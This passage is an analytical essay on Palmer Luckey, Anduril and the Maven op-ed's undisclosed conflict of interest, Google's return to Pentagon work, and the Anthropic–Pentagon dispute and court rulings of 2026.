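The idea of a virtual view for soldiers survived more directly in the Army's combat goggles. Microsoft had been developing them since 2018, and Anduril joined the project in September 2024. Mathews reported that the deal could bring the two companies up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Lattice draws a 3D map of the battlefield inside the goggles to help soldiers find a safe route and tell allies from enemies. Anduril also won an Army contract worth up to $20 billion in March 2026, according to Mathews (2026). The first Maven contract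 probably paid a tiny fraction of either amount.

### What the op-ed left out

The Intercept faults Luckey and Stephens for not telling readers of their op-ed that Anduril was beginning work on Maven. It does not accuse them of concealing the company itself, which would have been difficult because Wired had already published a detailed profile of it. Readers who knew the two men's names could have guessed that they made money from defence work, but not that they had business in the programme they were writing about. Luckey's *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, the short notice on his website, mentions neither Anduril nor Maven.

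Anduril had little to gain from Google taking the op-ed's advice to stay in Maven, because Google would then have been a much richer rival for the Pentagon's AI work. Anduril had more to gain from persuading engineers that military work was honourable, because it needed to hire them and was an obvious place to apply for Google employees who agreed with the op-ed. Luckey complained that many of the best engineers were "stuck in Silicon Valley" at companies that did not want to work on national security.

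Anduril was also seeking public money. In 2018 it paid $290,000 to Invariant, a lobbying firm founded by the Democratic fundraiser Heather Podesta. The lobbying filings mention border-security spending and educating lawmakers about AI and autonomous systems for "military force protection" (guarding troops and bases). Anduril was doing that kind of work around two Marine bases. The Intercept's description of the filings does not mention Maven. In November 2018 Anduril hired Christian Brose, a former senior aide on the Senate committee that oversees defence spending, and two months later it joined a consortium that helps contractors bid for military work.

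The conflict of interest is clearer in Anduril's submission to the government's AI strategy, in which an employee suggested that American officials consider China's approach, a multibillion-dollar programme for ambitious AI projects, start-ups and academic research. Luckey's public warnings about China were therefore also an argument for spending more on companies like his own, though they may still be correct.

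The omission mainly makes Luckey and Stephens look less candid. Whether shunning the military makes war more likely doesn't depend on who is asking, so readers could judge that argument without knowing about the contract. But Luckey and Stephens also vouched for their own good intentions in the op-ed, and a reader who knew about the Maven work might reasonably have given that assurance less weight.

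Readers also missed evidence about what the Pentagon wanted from Maven besides video analysis, which Luckey and Stephens were well placed to learn. If The Intercept is right about the research, this included software for directing unmanned vehicles in combat. That evidence would have strengthened the protesters' prediction about where the technology was going, though it would not have settled whether Google should help.

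The authors have a fairly good defence. If Anduril's contract restricted publicity as Google's did, its founders could not simply announce the work. The Intercept's wording, that Anduril "was beginning" as the op-ed went to print, also leaves open whether the company had signed anything by then. And Luckey's opinion was older than the contract. He had founded Anduril before the public knew that Google was working on Maven, and he would very likely have written the same op-ed without a Maven contract.

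This makes it implausible that the contract bought his opinion, but it doesn't fully excuse the silence. Even if a secrecy clause prevented Anduril from announcing its work, Luckey and Stephens didn't have to write a newspaper column about Google's withdrawal from the same programme. They could have asked the Pentagon for permission to mention Anduril's work, or made their case without Maven. Their readers didn't learn of Anduril's part in it until the following March, when The Intercept reported it.

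## How the dispute over military AI changed, and Luckey's part in it

Google's Maven contract ran out in March 2019, the same month The Intercept reported on Anduril's Maven contract. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Luckey had wanted Google to work with the military, and it now does, on far broader terms than Maven's. It is less clear whether he had much to do with the change.

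### Google's return to military work

Google gradually returned to seeking Pentagon work. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, saying in part that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. By November 2021 it was pursuing the replacement for that contract. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion deal alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

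Russia invaded Ukraine between those two dates. The war probably made many engineers and investors more comfortable with defence work, since Ukraine was defending itself and relied on cheap drones and commercial satellite internet. But Google had started pursuing the cloud contract three months before the invasion, so the war can't explain the company's first step back toward military work.

In February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons and its pledge about surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a blog post he co-wrote, and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. The post's reasoning closely resembles what Luckey said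 in Lisbon in 2018, though by 2025 it was also the mainstream view in Washington.

That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot. Google added AI agents in March 2026 for jobs such as summarising meeting notes and building budgets. The agents ran only on unclassified systems.

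### The protest of 2026

Google employees objected when the company began negotiating over classified systems. In late April 2026, they sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all such work. It had more than 600 signatures, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The signatories also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to review military deals.

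The signatories named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the uses they feared. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted them as saying they knew from working on AI that these systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". But their main argument was that Google could not control how its models were used on classified networks. These networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. They concluded that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Maven protesters had worried that the Pentagon could put Google's software to new uses after delivery, and on a classified network Google might never learn of those uses.

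News of the agreement broke the next day. Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of technology companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). That statement didn't answer the employees' point about control, and the agreement itself answers it only in small part. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the agreement's limits on mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight are advisory, and the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings.

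Google still refuses some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms.

Employee opposition succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2026, partly because fewer people signed. Roughly one in 300 of Alphabet's more than 180,000 employees signed in 2026, compared with one in twenty for the Maven letter. The signatures may understate the opposition, since a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. More than 20 signatories were directors or vice presidents. Current and former employees told Fortune that workers had lost much of their leverage since Maven. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Pentagon also had far more money to offer than in 2018.

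Google's managers had already wanted military work in 2018 and gave up Maven only under pressure from their staff, so they didn't need Luckey to persuade them. The change between 2018 and 2026 was largely in how much pressure their employees could put on them.

Some employees still left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who had signed the letter, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

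Her objection, which goes beyond the letter's, is that AI might make wars easier to start or widen even if Google could monitor every use of its models and every use were lawful. Luckey, by contrast, believes better weapons deter attacks. Both views are hard to test, and the Iran war shows only that AI made the strikes faster.

### Anthropic's two limits

When its own dispute began, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more deeply involved in military work than Google had been. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The terms for the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2026).

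In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

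The first reason is a manufacturer's judgement about its own product, and it is hard to see why an election would settle it. The second is more awkward for Anthropic, and Luckey's argument is strongest against it. If a use is legal and elected leaders want it, a company that forbids it is replacing the legislature's view of what the law should be with its own.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the government. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had until then reserved for foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from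 any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

### Who should decide

Luckey supported the designation. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, he said he would have gone further.

Luckey's main argument is that decisions about military technology should stay "in the hands of the people", by which he means the government they elect, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. He said a defence company that goes beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". He applies this to Anduril, which he says will sell to whomever the United States government allows. He also compared Anthropic with the Google of 2018. If companies like Google had got their way, he said, the heads of technology companies would have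 had more say over foreign policy than the president, which he called "really, really dangerous".

He made a more practical argument to Axios. If every supplier attaches its own conditions, the Pentagon ends up with "a patchwork of different regulations". Before each operation, planners would have to check whether it complied with five companies' different rules, which would be a real burden, particularly in a war.

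Anthropic had conceded much of the democratic argument. Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered more than once to help it move to another supplier. He claimed a say only over what Anthropic sold. When a company refuses to sell its product for some purpose, the government is still free to use another company's. After Google left Maven, the Pentagon continued the project without it, and the president still controlled American foreign policy.

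Even some of Anthropic's critics accept that a supplier may refuse to work with the government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected to a ruling in Anthropic's favour but granted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". American law, made by elected legislators, generally lets companies turn customers away. Legislators also passed the Defense Production Act for cases where the government cannot do without a supplier, and Hegseth threatened to use it but didn't.

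Luckey's worry is more reasonable when there is only one good supplier. If no other model could do the job, Anthropic's terms would amount to a policy that the Pentagon had to follow. For a time, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and arrangements with OpenAI and xAI soon replaced the exclusive one.

The patchwork argument supports buying from companies with simpler terms, but not Hegseth's first order, which barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Luckey also undercut the argument in the same interview when he put part of the blame on the personalities involved and said that somebody with more tact "could have gotten something equivalent to those policies". If the Pentagon would have agreed to equivalent limits from a more tactful negotiator, it could evidently accept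 a patchwork.

OpenAI's contract raises the same problem. OpenAI said its agreement had the same safeguards Anthropic wanted. Either those safeguards bind the Pentagon, in which case the patchwork already exists and the Pentagon agreed to it, or OpenAI got less than it said. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI's models also run on classified networks.

"The people" may not agree with Luckey either. The February 2026 poll that ITIF reported found that most Americans thought technology companies should be allowed to limit how their AI is used. A poll doesn't have the authority of an election, though, and Congress could settle the matter with a law.

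### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had issued it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin also doubted that the fear was sincere. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

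The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version, and could use that training to deny the Pentagon a function it needs. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Unlike Lin, the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

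Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is the part of the two cases most relevant to Luckey's argument. The best reply to him is that a supplier may decline the government's terms and the government may then buy elsewhere. If declining can get a company labelled a national-security risk, the company has that choice in principle but risks serious harm by using it. Neither court decided whether Luckey is right about who should set the rules. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

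Some former military leaders and technology workers took the same side in the dispute. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, former heads of the armed services, and employees of Google and OpenAI.

Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

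### How much of this was Luckey's doing

Luckey claims that Anduril brought Silicon Valley's attention back to defence. The claim is most plausible for investors. Venture capitalists had long avoided weapons companies because the Pentagon buys slowly and from firms it already knows, and Anduril showed that a start-up could grow large anyway. Investors valued it at $4.6 billion in June 2021, $8.5 billion in December 2022 and $30.5 billion in June 2025. The Army contract of March 2026, worth up to $20 billion, also shows that the Pentagon will buy from a newcomer, although the Army may spend much less than that.

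Anduril has also brought particular companies into military work. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help it defend against drones. In May 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to build headsets for soldiers with Anduril, eight years after parting with Luckey. These are the clearest cases of Anduril changing what a large technology company did, although OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024.

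Palantir has a better claim to have come first, since it was selling software to the military and intelligence agencies more than a decade before Anduril existed. In 2016 it won a lawsuit that forced the Army to consider commercial products before paying for custom ones, which helped the start-ups that followed. Three of Luckey's four co-founders at Anduril had worked at Palantir. The Pentagon had opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to find suppliers like these.

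Most of Anduril's growth came after Russia invaded Ukraine, when demand for drones and for defences against them rose everywhere. Anduril may have helped to turn investors towards defence, but it also benefited greatly from a shift that would have happened anyway. Rivalry with China had a similar effect, and the Pentagon had already made competition with China and Russia its central concern in January 2018, months before Luckey's op-ed.

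Money and politics probably explain the change better than any argument does. The 2026 defence budget had $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to The Next Web, and for 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. By then, a company that turned the Pentagon down risked losing the business and being treated as Anthropic was. Luckey supported Trump long before most of the industry's leaders sought Trump's favour, which helps explain his standing with the administration, but he was not responsible for Trump's election.

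Other technology executives made the same case as Luckey. In October 2018, two months after the op-ed, Amazon's Jeff Bezos said that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Microsoft's leaders told their protesting staff much the same. Their companies could take Google's place, while Anduril was then a small start-up.

In the Anthropic dispute, Luckey's public remarks followed the government's. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 27 February he wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Luckey's remarks about "corporatocracy" appeared a week later. Luckey may have pressed the point in private beforehand, but there is no public evidence that he did, and the similarity between the two men's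 remarks alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

The firmest evidence of Luckey's influence on the government is his appointment on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth named him a co-director of Project Meridian, with Elon Musk and former Speaker of the House Newt Gingrich. According to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026), they are to identify the weapons and technologies the military will need, including AI and autonomous systems, and propose ways to start developing and fielding them. The post gives Luckey a formal say in what the Pentagon should buy. But it is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind between 2018 and 2025, since governments also appoint people who already agree with them.

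It also revives the conflict of interest in his 2018 op-ed, on a much larger scale. McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. This time the public knows about his company. Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies", but a list of technologies that the military must master will affect both. The findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.
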